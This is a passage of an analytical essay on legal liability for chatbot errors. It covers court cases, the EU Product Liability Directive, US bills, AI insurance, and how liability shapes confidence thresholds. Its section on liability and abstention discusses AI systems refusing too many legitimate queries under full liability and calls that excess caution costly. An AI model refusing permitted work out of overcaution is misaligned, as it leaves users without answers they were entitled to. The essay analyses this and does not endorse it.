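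Developers have done better in court. In China, a chatbot gave a user named Liang wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the promise didn't bind the company, Liang hadn't suffered actual harm, and the company had taken reasonable care by using standard industry techniques and displaying prominent warnings (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, 2026).

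The Hangzhou court chose negligence over strict liability partly because it considered generative AI a service without standardised, stable quality measures that anyone could inspect. A published error rate like the one described in the previous section would weaken that argument. The court also expected ordinary services to match only the average reliability on the market, so a seller could meet the standard with a model that guesses as often as its rivals' models do. The court would require more of services that deal with health or safety.

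In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed the accusation, and the court found no negligence.

Google's legal position is less secure. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held the company liable for false claims in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false AI-generated statements that he had committed sexual assault. A judge let the case continue in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

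| Case | Defendant's role | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deploying business | Liable for negligence | C$650.88 in damages, C$812.02 with interest and fees |
| Hamm clinic | Deploying business | Injunction, with an appeal allowed | None |
| Hangzhou chatbot | Developer | Claim dismissed | None |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Developer | Judgment for OpenAI | None |
| Starbuck v. Google | Developer | Still in progress | None so far |

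Awards this small would barely affect how a large company trains a model. Awards for physical injury could be much larger. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pending case in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

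The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were at fault. It treats software as a product, and its explanatory recitals confirm that this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet.

The directive applies to products that first go on the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. It is less clear how the date applies to a model already on sale, though a model substantially changed by an update counts as a new product.

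All 27 member states have to pass matching national laws by 9 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another twelve had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

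The biggest limit is the kind of loss that counts:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, unless its use is exclusively professional | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of data not used professionally | Privacy violations and discrimination, by themselves |

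Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the insurer couldn't use it to recover its own losses from the developer. A policyholder whom the assistant wrongly assured of flood cover would probably fail too, because the flood damaged the house and the wrong answer caused only a financial loss. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, and the directive wouldn't change that either. National contract and negligence law still applies to such losses.

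Even an injured person would have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so it wouldn't be enough to show that a rival's model guesses less. Under the recitals, information is also not a product. In a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's top court held that the newspaper wasn't defective for printing a health tip that injured a reader. A court will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, like that tip, or a failure of the software that produced it.

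If the directive does apply, it deals with several of the weaknesses described above:

- **Disclaimers:** A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and warnings don't make a defective product safe.
- **Proof:** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect, though the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex.
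- **Several companies:** A business that sells an AI system under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The developer can be liable as well if its model is a defective component, and the claimant can recover the full amount from either.
- **Modified models:** A host that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control becomes a manufacturer too. Heavy quantization might qualify if it increases the risk in a way the developer didn't foresee.

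A developer can escape liability for its component if the defect came from the other company's design or instructions. If the insurer told a model never to say "I don't know", for example, the developer could blame the insurer. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is still liable.

### Proposals and statutes beyond product liability

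The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, including some for financial loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a socialist member, also discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

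In the United States, liability still depends mainly on state law. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". As DLA Piper notes, these companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law therefore removes one defense but doesn't impose strict liability.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 took opposite approaches. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about the systems' limits. Her bill would reward disclosure but leave the professional to pay for errors.

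### What insurers could add

Insurance could cover damages that sellers can't pay, but some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In July, Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. A business whose policy excludes AI errors has to pay for them itself, which gives it a reason to prevent them, but its customers may get nothing if the business fails.

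Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Armilla introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay out when a model performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. An insurer that tests models this way could charge less to cover models that make fewer confident errors, so the premium would reflect the error rate even for buyers who never looked at it.

Suppose an assistant answers 120,000 queries a year and gets 10% wrong, and its owner pays an average of 5 cents in claims per error. Expected claims are $600 a year. The check described earlier would reduce them to $240 and cost $186 in computing. If the owner's insurance premium fell by the full $360, the savings would cover the computing but not the $6,300 in staff time for declined queries.

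### Whether liability would improve abstention or increase refusals

A seller that pays for errors has a reason to let its model answer only when the model's confidence is high enough. But the seller may set the confidence threshold too high, because it pays for the harm from a wrong answer and receives only part of the benefit from a right one.

If an answer saves the user $0.50 and an error costs $5, as in the insurer's draft requirement, the best cut-off for the user is 90%. If the seller earns 5 cents per answer, its own cut-off depends on how many errors it pays for:

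| Errors the seller pays for | Expected payment per error | Seller answers if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.00 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | $0.50 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | $0.05 | 0% |

Full liability makes this seller too cautious, and weak liability has no effect. If the seller pays for one error in ten, it happens to choose the same cut-off as the user. A higher price per answer would also reduce the excess caution, because the seller would lose more by refusing to answer.

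Any confidence cut-off above zero makes good self-assessment more valuable, because a seller whose model accurately ranks its answers by confidence can refuse only the doubtful ones and keep more customers. Liability and competition together could therefore reward well-judged abstention, if enough errors lead to claims.

Liability can encourage excessive caution. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly American heart patients and found that laws limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Some of the care that liability had encouraged evidently did little good. A chatbot that sends every health question to a doctor could waste money in the same way.

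A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" costs the seller less than abstention or a check. It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help a user decide which to trust. The Hangzhou court gave the developer credit for such warnings, while the EU directive gives them much less weight. A court could reward self-assessment by giving credit only for warnings attached to doubtful answers.

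### Whether sellers would avoid recording doubts

Liability could also discourage a seller from measuring confidence. Suppose the assistant assures a policyholder that flood damage is covered, and the insurer's records show that the assistant's confidence was only 55%. The policyholder's lawyer could argue that the insurer knew the answer was doubtful and sent it anyway. An insurer that never measured confidence would have no such record.

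Starbuck claims that Google's chatbot said Google had deliberately biased it against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses whether such statements could help prove "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the risk. The judge declined to rule out the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence because it may be another hallucination. A log that recorded low confidence in a damaging claim about a real person could be far more persuasive.

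This problem is worse under negligence, where the seller's liability depends partly on what it knew. Under strict liability, ignorance is no defence, and the seller gains more from finding and preventing errors. But the EU directive still requires proof of a defect, and confidence records could help provide that proof.

Lawmakers could encourage sellers to keep confidence scores by barring the use of those scores as proof of negligence. American federal courts already treat evidence of later safety improvements this way, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. But this rule would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. Lawmakers could instead require sellers to record confidence in high-stakes uses and let courts presume a defect when the records are missing. The EU directive already allows that presumption when a product lacks logging that the law requires, so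 the EU would only need to add confidence scores to the required logs.
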